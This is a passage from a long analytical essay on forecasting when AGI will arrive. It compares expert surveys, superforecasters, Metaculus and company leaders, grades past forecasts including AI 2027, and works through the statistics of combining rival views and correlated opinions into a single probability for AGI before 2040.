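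Turning the answers into a curve takes more judgement. Each respondent gives only three points, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues 2022) compares several methods on a survey from 2019. The 50 percent date hardly changed, but some methods gave much steeper curves than others. The usual type of curve also assumes that AGI is certain to arrive eventually. These choices matter more for a forecast of 85 percent than for a median.

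Zhang and colleagues collected forecasts from 296 researchers of when machines would together be able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is an easier test than the one in the 2023 survey, yet the 50 percent date was 2060. They also resurveyed participants from the 2016 survey. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50 percent date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be due to chance.

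Researchers as a group changed their forecasts late. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, their date for AI that can do all tasks moved only from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in one year, after the release of ChatGPT. Progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Knowing how to build AI systems evidently didn't help researchers much in predicting how fast those systems would improve.

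### Newer panels and company leaders

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

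The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent. These figures are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057, seven years later than the 2050 in the institute's heading. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median date assuming that it happens was slightly earlier, at 2047.

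LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding, because AI doesn't meet it if it falls short in even one profession. The same experts were more confident that AI would have an enormous effect on society. They gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 its importance would be comparable to electricity's, another 24 percent that it would be comparable to agriculture's, and another 11 percent that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Their chance of transformative AI by 2040 is therefore between 35 and 70 percent, depending on where one places the industrial revolution on this scale, compared with about 20 percent for AGI. These answers can be consistent, because AI could transform society while still performing worse than the best professionals in some occupations.

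Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has nearly 2,000 forecasts on a question about when AGI will arrive. In February 2026 they averaged a 25 percent chance by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. These figures imply a hazard of about 10 percent a year after 2029, and if this continued, the chance before 2040 would be about 73 percent. 80,000 Hours notes that the question's definition of AGI is too strict in requiring robotic skills, which could delay the date, and too loose in not requiring AI to complete long projects on its own or have new scientific insights.

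The leaders of AI companies expect AGI sooner than any of these groups do. In January 2025 they predicted it within two to five years. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gives a 50 percent chance by 2028 to what he calls minimal AGI, an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. A forecaster could give very different probabilities for the two kinds of AGI by 2030, but high probabilities for both by 2040.

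### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. They worked in teams and could win prizes for giving well-argued reasons. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar compares several ways of inferring the superforecasters' views from their answers, and the results differ widely.

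In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.8 percent chance of arriving by 2070. During the tournament, they had forecast some of the inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the necessary training. With their median forecasts as inputs, the model gives about a 35 percent chance by 2070, roughly nine times the superforecasters' own estimate.

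Differences in definitions, and possibly in assumptions, explain part of the gap. The calculation kept Cotra's own estimates of how much computation is needed, which the superforecasters may not have accepted. The survey also defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which the world economy is more than 15 percent larger than in any earlier year, whereas the model is about AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Hadshar warns that the 35 percent figure isn't what the superforecasters believed.

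But some of the superforecasters' answers contradict each other directly. In the same survey, they gave only a 3 percent chance that economic growth would exceed 15 percent in any year before 2100. This is the same event as transformative AI, with a deadline 30 years later than in the 2070 question, so its probability can't be lower. The experts were even less consistent, giving 16 percent by 2070 and 10 percent by 2100. About 26 percent of the superforecasters thought AGI at least 50 percent likely by 2070, yet about 38 percent agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072.

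These inconsistencies come from a follow-up survey that offered no reward for accuracy, so people may have answered quickly. Even the tournament forecasts depend on which event people were forecasting. Superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that "advanced AI" would arrive by 2060, and to count, it had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a skilled questioner and several other tests. Someone who says that superforecasters are sceptical about AGI could be referring to any of these numbers.

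The organisers couldn't wait until 2070 to award prizes, so they scored distant questions partly by how well forecasters predicted other people's forecasts. This scoring gave forecasters a reason to think hard, but it also rewarded them for guessing the consensus. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38 percent, while the spread among the AI experts, only nine of whom answered, grew by 35 percent. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT was released, so the superforecasters' agreement soon became an outdated guide to the evidence.

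The table compares the main forecasts. The last column interpolates linearly between published figures, except for Metaculus, where it assumes a constant hazard rate after 2029.

| Forecasters | Event | 50% date | Rough chance before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Advanced AI | 2060 | 13% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI can do every task | 2047 | 38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI can do every occupation | 2116 | 11% |
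| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI that most of the panel recognises | about 2057 | 20% |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI, including robotic skills | 2033 | 73% |

None of these groups gives a probability as high as 85 percent. All of the forecasts came before METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, and the three from 2022 and 2023 also came before the current generation of AI agents.

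### How recent forecasts turned out

The best available test of these groups is how well the same kinds of people predicted nearer events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

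| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
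| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread how scores rise. On the scale where progress is steady, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, but he had treated it more like going from 10 to 12 percent.

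The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median date was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Most of the misses come from AI's unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics and programming, so they are not independent. Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd's results are therefore good evidence that people underestimate how fast test scores rise, but not that they underestimate how fast AI changes the economy.

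Older forecasts show a similar split. A study published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which offered cash prizes, underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Metaculus's forecasts about AI were better than chance but less accurate than its forecasts in general.

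Forecasts of benchmark scores have sometimes been accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that the median survey forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The forecasts were too low for computer use (60 percent against a result of 72.6) and for Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62 against 82). On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, respondents expected 88 percent and AI reached 81.

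Company leaders' forecasts look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which counted one success among the first five prominent predictions to reach their deadlines. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that it would write 90 percent of code that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. The result also partly reflects the scoring. The ledger counts an event that happens six months late as a failure, while Todd treats it as a near miss, and a six-month delay hardly matters for a forecast about 2040.

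Vague wording makes leaders' forecasts harder to grade. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* quoted a 2023 interview in which Amodei said that AI might be "basically like a generally well educated human" in two or three years. He meant that it would seem that way to someone who talked to it for about an hour. He was arguably right on that definition, but someone who remembers only "human-level AI in two or three years" would count it as a failed forecast of AGI.

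Predictions of AGI itself have a longer and less encouraging history. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made. Experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and older predictions that had already failed. It is too early to check the surveys. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 since 1972, and every combined forecast put AGI after 2030.

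### LEAP's forecast for eight-hour tasks

One of LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts is already close to being settled. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80 percent success rate on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

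From there, the horizon needs 1.4 more doublings to reach eight hours. It would get there around October 2026 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in early 2027 if it doubles every 196 days, METR's slowest estimate. By November the best models had reached a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours, which corresponds to roughly ten hours at 80 percent. In October, Todd had estimated a lower figure of around six hours by the end of the year. On either estimate, AI reaches eight hours about three years before the experts' median date.

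A forecast can be good even if its median date turns out to be too late, since it put half of the probability on earlier dates. But the experts expected the next two and a half doublings to take about four years, when the measure they were forecasting had been doubling in well under a year. They must have expected a sharp slowdown or given the trend very little weight.

### The grading of AI 2027

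*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because Kokotajlo and the other writers filled it with specific numbers. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 percent.

AI 2027 goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress from its publication in April 2025 onward ran at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this period would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90 percent, it would last from spring 2027 to spring 2028.

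The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave between 58 and 66 percent, averaging them individually gave 75 percent, and the median prediction was at 84 percent. Programming scores rose more slowly than the scenario predicted. The best result on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, compared with a predicted 85 percent. Revenue rose faster than predicted. The scenario gives the leading company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but by then Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

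There are two figures for progress on the time horizon, 1.04 and 0.66 times the expected speed, because the group's original graph contained an error. The grade for coding uplift fell because Lifland and Kokotajlo now think AI was helping programmers less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so their forecast had the wrong starting point as well as the wrong speed.

Some scepticism is reasonable because they were grading their own work, but they published the individual results and their first grade was unflattering. Their median forecasts were also later than the scenario's dates, so they roughly expected progress to be somewhat slower than 100 percent of the scenario's pace. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. This record covers only the run-up to the scenario's boldest claim, that automated coding leads to superintelligence within about a year. Events in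 2025 could not test that claim.

### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Forecasts of AGI have moved so much that it is tempting to predict where they will go next. A coherent forecaster can't do this with her own probabilities. Her probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one:

P(arrival) = Σ P(evidence e) × P(arrival, given e)

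Suppose a forecaster's probability is 75 percent and she thinks next year's models are equally likely to move her to 90 or 70. The average is 80, so she should already be at 80. If she is sure she will be at 85 percent by the summer, she should say 85 percent now.

The rule allows her to expect a small change in one direction, as long as a less likely but larger change in the other balances it. With a constant hazard of 13.6 percent a year, there is a 13.6 percent chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and an 85 percent forecast rises to 100 percent. Otherwise the forecast falls to about 83 percent. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 85 percent.

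Median dates don't follow the rule. On the same constant-hazard forecast, the median is always a little under five years away, so it moves a year later for each year that passes without AGI. Someone who watched only the median would think the forecaster kept changing her mind, even though she hadn't learned anything surprising.

On Metaculus, the median forecast went from about 50 years away in 2020 to about seven years away in February 2026, although the median date moved two years later during the last year of that period. Changes in who takes part can cause some of such a shift, since users who join because AI excites them may make the median earlier without anyone revising a forecast.

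Kokotajlo also moved his dates in both directions, later during 2025 and then earlier in April, August and November 2026. Three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time even if each direction were equally likely, so the last three moves are very weak evidence that he reacts too slowly. A long series of small moves in one direction would be stronger evidence.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows a larger group of forecasters. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, and several moved them later during 2025. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they were all reacting to the same few models, mainly Anthropic's. The essay's author admits to having a feeling about which way the next revision will go, and recognises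 that this is a reason to revise now.

This history suggests that opinion about AGI can shift by decades within a few years, which is a reason to be less sure of any current consensus, including one that favours 2027. It doesn't show that the next shift will be towards earlier dates.

### Incentives, selection and copying

The leaders of AI companies know the most about unreleased models, but they also have to raise money, and few people would run such a company if they thought AGI was a century away. Selection affects the other groups too. Metaculus's AI questions and serious AI forecasting both attract people who are unusually interested in AI, while people who think AGI is impossible, or too distant to put a date on, often don't publish a forecast.

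Surveys of published researchers reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but Zhang and colleagues heard back from only 20 percent of the people they contacted, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities. A broad sample also includes many specialists who have never thought much about when AGI will arrive.

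A biased group can still provide some evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it was coming. Since some people there do expect it, their view should count slightly in favour. Suppose insiders would predict this in 95 percent of futures where an Automated Coder arrives by 2029 and in 80 percent of futures where it doesn't. Hearing their predictions would raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.2, while hearing none would divide the odds by four.

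Forecasters also copy one another, often openly. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's views, and Alexander sided with Lifland. Each decision is sensible for the person making it, but anyone who counts Alexander, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt as four independent opinions counts Lifland's judgement several times.

Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. If n forecasts are equally reliable and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as that of

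n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. Even at a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,714 researchers who gave a date for all tasks are worth about ten. A large sample shows precisely what researchers think, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

The same problem weakens an argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organisation RAND. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think the general move towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. They call these methods independent, but add that they share significant limitations. However, people who answer surveys and trade in prediction markets read about the computing-power models, and forecasters using all three methods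 saw ChatGPT. Their agreement is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. A forecaster can learn more from such people by asking them to explain their forecasts than by averaging the forecasts. It also helps to ask what they thought before they heard anyone else's forecast.

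### From short questions to 2040

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that were settled quickly. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence on whether their skill extends to technical subjects or to forecasts decades ahead. According to Sarma and colleagues, the field lacks settled forecasts for checking calibration. A group that was right about AI in 2026 might have expected fast progress everywhere, and it would look as good as a group that understood why progress was fast.

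A forecaster might still want to correct LEAP's 20 percent for the panel's tendency to expect progress too late. Its experts expected to wait about four years for AI to do eight-hour tasks, and the real wait is probably less than one year. If their waiting times for AGI should all be half as long, the chance of AGI before 2040 rises from 20 to about 45 percent. If they should be a quarter as long, it rises to about 70 percent. This kind of correction can't raise the chance above 80 percent, because the experts gave a 20 percent chance of no recognised AGI before 2100, and shortening the other waits doesn't change that.

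Correcting by a factor of four would assume that the panel is as wrong about AGI as it was about programming tasks with clear instructions. The AGI question covers every non-physical occupation, including work that depends on judgement, where AI has improved but started from a much lower level. Forecasters who expected slow change in the broad economy have been right so far, but possibly only because the effects take time to appear. The next few years will be a better test of that than the last 18 months.

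LEAP's members corrected their own forecasts only slightly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 rose by 0.2 levels on the ten-level scale that includes electricity and agriculture. The superforecasters' average, which had started lower, rose by almost 0.4. About 15 percent of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered it by that much.

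## Combining the evidence into one probability

Trends, feedback loops and possible delays leave a forecaster with several rival views of AI progress, each giving a different chance of AGI before 2040. To get a single figure, she decides how likely each view is to be right. She multiplies that weight, w, by the chance of arrival if the view is right, q, and adds up the results:

P(AGI before 2040) = Σ w × q

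Statisticians call this a mixture of models. The formula is exact if one and only one of the views is right, so the weights have to add up to 100 percent.

This illustration uses three views of AI progress and invented numbers. On the first view, AI takes over most AI research and progress speeds up. On the second, AI keeps improving but more slowly, because the feedback loop fades and growth in computing power slows. On the third, current methods stop short of AGI until somebody has a fundamentally new idea.

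| View | Weight | Chance before 2040 if the view is right | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid automated research | 60% | 97% | 58.20% |
| Slower continued trends | 25% | 85% | 21.25% |
| New ideas needed | 15% | 35% | 5.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 84.70% |

The total is about 85 percent. The new-ideas view has the smallest weight but accounts for 9.75 of the remaining 15 points. Its probability of 35 percent is roughly what she would get if fundamental advances came once a decade and she thought AGI was three times as likely to need two advances as one. If she were sure AGI needed only one, that probability would rise to 63 percent and the total to 89 percent.

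The weights affect the total more than small changes to the probabilities do. Doubling the weight on new ideas to 30 percent and cutting the weight on rapid research to 45 percent lowers the total to about 75 percent. Lowering the rapid-research view's probability from 97 to 95 percent lowers the total by only 1.2 points.

The estimates for the three views all leave out the possibility of a ban. If she gives a 10 percent chance to an effective ban that starts before AGI arrives and lasts past 2040, the original total falls to 0.9 × 84.7, or about 76 percent. This calculation assumes that a ban is equally likely on every view. If a ban is three or four times more likely on the two slower views than on the fastest one, but still 10 percent likely overall, the result changes by only one point.

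### How much doubt an 85 percent forecast allows

A view with weight w and probability q contributes w(1 − q) to the chance that AGI does not arrive before 2040. Other views can add to that chance but can't reduce it. A total of at least 85 percent therefore requires

w(1 − q) ≤ 0.15, or w ≤ 0.15/(1 − q)

For a view that gives 35 percent, the limit is 0.15/0.65, or about 23 percent. She can reach that limit only if every other view gives a 100 percent chance of AGI before 2040. The last column of the table shows the limit if the other views give 97 percent instead.

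| Chance before 2040 on the doubtful view | Highest weight, if the other views give 100% | Highest weight, if the other views give 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 12% |
| 20% | 19% | 16% |
| 35% | 23% | 19% |
| 50% | 30% | 26% |
| 70% | 50% | 44% |

The limit is even tighter in the illustration. The rapid-research and slower-trends views together average 93 percent, so the weight on new ideas can be at most 14.5 percent, which is the weight she already gives them.

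The limit makes 85 percent easier to argue about. Someone who thinks there is a one in three chance that AGI needs new ideas, and accepts the 35 percent, can't consistently forecast 85 percent, however impressive the recent trends are. A possible ban makes the limit stricter. If there is a 10 percent chance of a ban, an overall forecast of 85 percent requires more than 94 percent without one, so the new-ideas view can have a weight of at most 8.5 percent.

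### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Many forecasters instead average the log-odds of the probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50 percent and grows without limit as p approaches 100 percent. In the illustration, the log-odds of 97, 85 and 35 percent are 3.48, 1.73 and −0.62. Their weighted average is 2.43, which converts back to 92 percent. Switching to this rule roughly doubles the odds, from 5.5 to 1 to about 11 to 1.

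When the views are rivals, 92 percent is wrong. Suppose she raises the rapid-research view's probability of AGI from 97 to 99.9 percent. The ordinary average rises to 86 percent, but the log-odds average jumps to 99 percent. She still gives a 15 percent chance to a view on which AGI probably won't arrive in time, and that view alone contributes nearly 10 percentage points to the overall chance of no AGI.

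Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each common rule for combining probabilities gives the correct answer. Averaging probabilities is correct when the numbers describe alternative cases, only one of which is real. If the numbers come from independent evidence about the same case, the forecaster should multiply the odds and correct for the shared starting estimate. Averaging log-odds is correct if every source has exaggerated its log-odds by a factor equal to the number of sources. It is also correct if all the sources have the same evidence, though they should then report the same number, and any kind of average would give that number.

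They also simulated how much using the wrong rule slows the growth of a gambler's money. When the evidence was independent, a gambler who averaged the probabilities had about 1/478 as much money after 100 bets as one who used the right rule. When the probabilities described alternative cases, averaging log-odds slowed growth very little, but multiplying the odds slowed it about as much as averaging the probabilities had with independent evidence.

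The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives another reason to prefer the ordinary average. Suppose three people divide their probability among AGI before 2030, AGI in the 2030s, and AGI later or never. Each gives 50 percent to a different period and 25 percent to each of the other two. Averaging log-odds gives each period 32.5 percent, for a total of only 97.5 percent. A commenter suggested rescaling the results to total 100 percent. The author objected that the probability of one period would then depend on whether anybody had asked about the others.

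Averaging log-odds still has a good record when the probabilities are people's overall judgements. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), it typically does better than ordinary averaging on real data, perhaps because it gives more weight to very low probabilities. In the comments on the essay, defenders of log-odds pointed out that it also did better on settled Metaculus questions.

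The newer *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any difference between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds. The researchers combined forecasts from 1,121 pairs of AI models and checked how often a pair did at least as well as a stronger model outside it. With equal weights, pairs did so 6.2 percent of the time using probabilities and 4.6 percent using log-odds, but log-odds did better when the researchers also counted pairs that came within 5 percent of the stronger model's score. Choosing the weights well mattered far more. When the researchers fitted them to earlier results and combined the probabilities directly, the success rate rose to 28 percent. But they had about 500 or more settled questions for fitting each pair, and there are no settled questions about the arrival of AGI.

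Epoch AI used both rules in a review of forecasts from around 2022. It averaged probabilities across models, because the models make alternative assumptions. It averaged log-odds across people and forecasting groups, because each had already weighed all the evidence they knew of. A forecaster can do the same, averaging probabilities across her own rival views and log-odds across a panel's opinions.

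### When methods agree

Suppose two analysts both start from the 3.4 percent base rate for AGI before 2040, and each studies some evidence and arrives at 40 percent. Each analyst's evidence then has a likelihood ratio of about 19. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, the two ratios multiply, and the combined probability is 93 percent. If the analysts read the same papers, the combined probability stays at 40 percent. If half of each analyst's evidence is shared, measured on the log-odds scale, it is about 74 percent.

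The analysts' figures alone don't show which of these answers is right, so the forecaster has to ask what evidence each analyst used. Tammet and colleagues found that no fixed correction to the log-odds fully solves the problem when sources share part of their evidence, because the right correction varies by case. Agreement between methods with common inputs still provides some support, since it makes errors less likely in the parts they don't share. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, although all three relied on the same projection of effective compute. A small adjustment like that is reasonable, but multiplying three likelihood ratios as if the methods were independent would not be.

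A similar mistake occurs when someone argues that AGI is likely because there are several ways to build it. Let c₁ and c₂ be the chances that two routes work, and s the chance that a requirement they share is met. If everything else about them is independent, the chance that at least one works is

c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂/s

Suppose both routes need computing power to keep growing, which has an 80 percent chance, and each also has a separate requirement of its own with a 70 percent chance of being met. Each route then has a 56 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 73 percent, not the 81 percent that results from treating them as independent. Adding more routes that need the same growth cannot raise this above 80 percent, so a forecaster who wants to justify 85 percent has to find a route that doesn't need it or become more confident that it will continue.

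A forecaster can also count the same news twice. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is a good reason to give more weight to rapid automated research, and it may separately be a reason to expect earlier arrival if that view is right. But if she raises her total probability again because the AI Futures Project moved its dates to 2027, she is mostly counting METR's estimate a second time.

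### Allowing for the whole list being wrong

All three views in the illustration could be mistaken, or the truth could be something she hasn't thought of. If m is the chance that her analysis fails and f is the probability she would give if it did, the total becomes

(1 − m) × 84.7% + m × f

Choosing f is the hardest part. If m is 10 percent, setting f to the base rate of 3.4 percent lowers the total to 77 percent, while setting it to 50 percent lowers the total only to 81 percent. The base rate is probably too low, because AI has made the same progress even if her explanation of it is wrong. Forecasts by people who don't share her assumptions are a better guide, as long as she hasn't already used them to set her weights.

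In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Halstead thought the group's model was too confident about when an Automated Coder would arrive. Partly because of unknown problems, Halstead cut the model's probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent. This is equivalent to assuming a 20 percent chance that the model is useless, and using fallback probabilities of 20 percent by 2030 and about 40 percent by 2035 if it is. Writing an adjustment this way is a useful check, because a forecaster may find that she doesn't believe the fallback probabilities it implies.

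Unknown mistakes can make a forecast date too late as well as too early. To allow for such mistakes, Lifland took 2030 as his median for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than an Automated Coder, when the group's earlier model gave December 2028. In August he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, but by November the group expected even a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Unlike a date, a probability of 85 percent has much more room to fall than to rise. Allowing for mistakes has to lower it unless the fallback probability is also above 85 percent.

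The allowance can overlap with doubts she has already counted. Alexander makes an allowance for being wrong about everything, then adds some for the rule of thumb that nothing dramatic ever happens, but these are largely the same doubt. In the illustration, if the 15 percent for new ideas already covers "something I haven't understood", she shouldn't subtract another 10 percent for the same reason.

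### Checking dates and definitions

A mixture gives a probability for every date, and a forecaster who has thought only about 2040 may disagree with its probabilities for other dates. Suppose the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is 75 percent under the rapid-research view, 35 percent under the slower-trends view and 8 percent under the new-ideas view. With the original weights, the combined probability is 55 percent. If she thinks AGI by 2030 is unlikely, she has to change a weight or explain why even rapid automated research would usually take until after 2030. Under the same mixture, if 2030 ends without AGI, her forecast for arrival before 2040 should be 66 percent.

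The probabilities in a mixture also have to refer to the same event. A forecaster can easily break this rule by taking the 97 percent from a forecast of AGI and the 85 percent from a trend in coding. If the 85 percent is the probability of an Automated Coder, and AGI would follow before 2040 in only 80 percent of those cases, then the probability of AGI under the slower-trends view is 68 percent, and the total drops to 80 percent.

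Some milestones imply others. An AI that beats experts at nearly all mental work can also replace a company's programmers, so AGI by a given date can't be more likely than an Automated Coder by that date. Lifland's August forecast implied roughly a 75 percent chance of an Automated Coder before 2040, so anyone who accepted it would have to give AGI by then a probability of about 75 percent or less.

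A forecaster can also go wrong by misreading what a published forecast assumes. Until August, the AI Futures Project's supplementary material implied that its forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. Its later figures all assume no such slowdown, so a forecaster who uses them still needs to lower her probability to account for a possible ban. If she starts from a forecast that already accounts for a ban, adjusting for it again makes her probability too low.

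### Whether the weights are only intuition

A weighted average of probabilities of 97, 85 and 35 percent can fall anywhere between 35 and 97 percent, depending on the weights. A forecaster who already feels 85 percent sure can adjust the weights until the average is 85 percent, but then the calculation explains her opinion without being evidence for it.

Epoch AI's review shows how much reasonable people can differ over the weights. Eight staff members weighted the same five models by how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be roughly right. Their weights for Cotra's biological anchors model ranged from 14 to 83 percent. Applying the weights of the two people at those extremes to the models' published figures gives a 16 percent chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 for one and 41 percent for the other. Davidson also set his initial weights by intuition.

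One safeguard against bias is to choose a model's inputs before seeing its results. The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried to do this in August, but admitted that they might have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple coding-uplift model before choosing his own uplift figures. The group had said in December 2025 that its members' overall views rested partly on its modelling and partly on intuition. It still defended the modelling, because so many considerations are hard to combine without a quantitative framework.

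The forecaster can also use evidence to update the weights. After each new piece of evidence, a view's weight should change in proportion to how probable the evidence was on that view. Suppose she began 2026 with equal weights on the three views. If she thinks the year's events had a 20 percent chance on the rapid-research view, 8 percent on slower trends and 5 percent on new ideas, her weights become 61, 24 and 15 percent, almost exactly those in the illustration. She still has to estimate those three chances by judgment, but other people can dispute them more easily than a general feeling about AI.

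Such probabilities are more convincing if she writes them down before the events. Suppose she now says that a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 65 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 on the rapid-research view, 10 percent on the slower-trends view and 2 percent on the new-ideas view. If none has arrived by then, her weight on the rapid-research view should fall from 60 to 36 percent. Even if she left the probabilities within each view unchanged, her forecast for AGI before 2040 would drop to 77 percent.

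## Whether a trend can justify high confidence

The record of AI progress doesn't guarantee that progress will continue. The time horizon could double every few months for seven years and stop in the eighth without contradiction. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century about all reasoning from the past to the future, and philosophers still disagree about how to answer him. But a forecaster who refused to reason this way couldn't forecast anything, including slow AI progress. Someone who expects no AGI by 2040 because seventy years of research haven't produced it is also extending a past pattern.

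Nobody has a conclusive argument that AGI will arrive before 2040, meaning one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. An 85 percent credence doesn't require one, since it already allows a 15 percent chance of being wrong. It requires only evidence strong enough to outweigh a low starting estimate.

The harder problem is choosing which pattern to extend. At least two fit AI's record up to 2026: AI is getting better at every kind of mental work, or only at work whose results somebody can check quickly and easily. Scores on programming tests should rise under both patterns, so another year of rising scores, however steep the rise, won't help a forecaster choose between them. The patterns differ over work such as running a company or choosing a research direction, which AGI must also be able to do.

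### The step from familiar to novel work

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) is a written debate between the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. Demski gave a 50 to 60 percent probability that AI able to improve itself without limit would arrive by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen thought people with forecasts like this were roughly arguing that AI may still do badly at truly creative tasks, but current research will soon fix that, because AI keeps succeeding at new tasks. He asked why success on the tasks AI has managed so far should spread to truly creative ones.

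His own argument is that a strong mind needs many ideas about how to learn and think, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found only a few. Demski replied to most of the steps individually.

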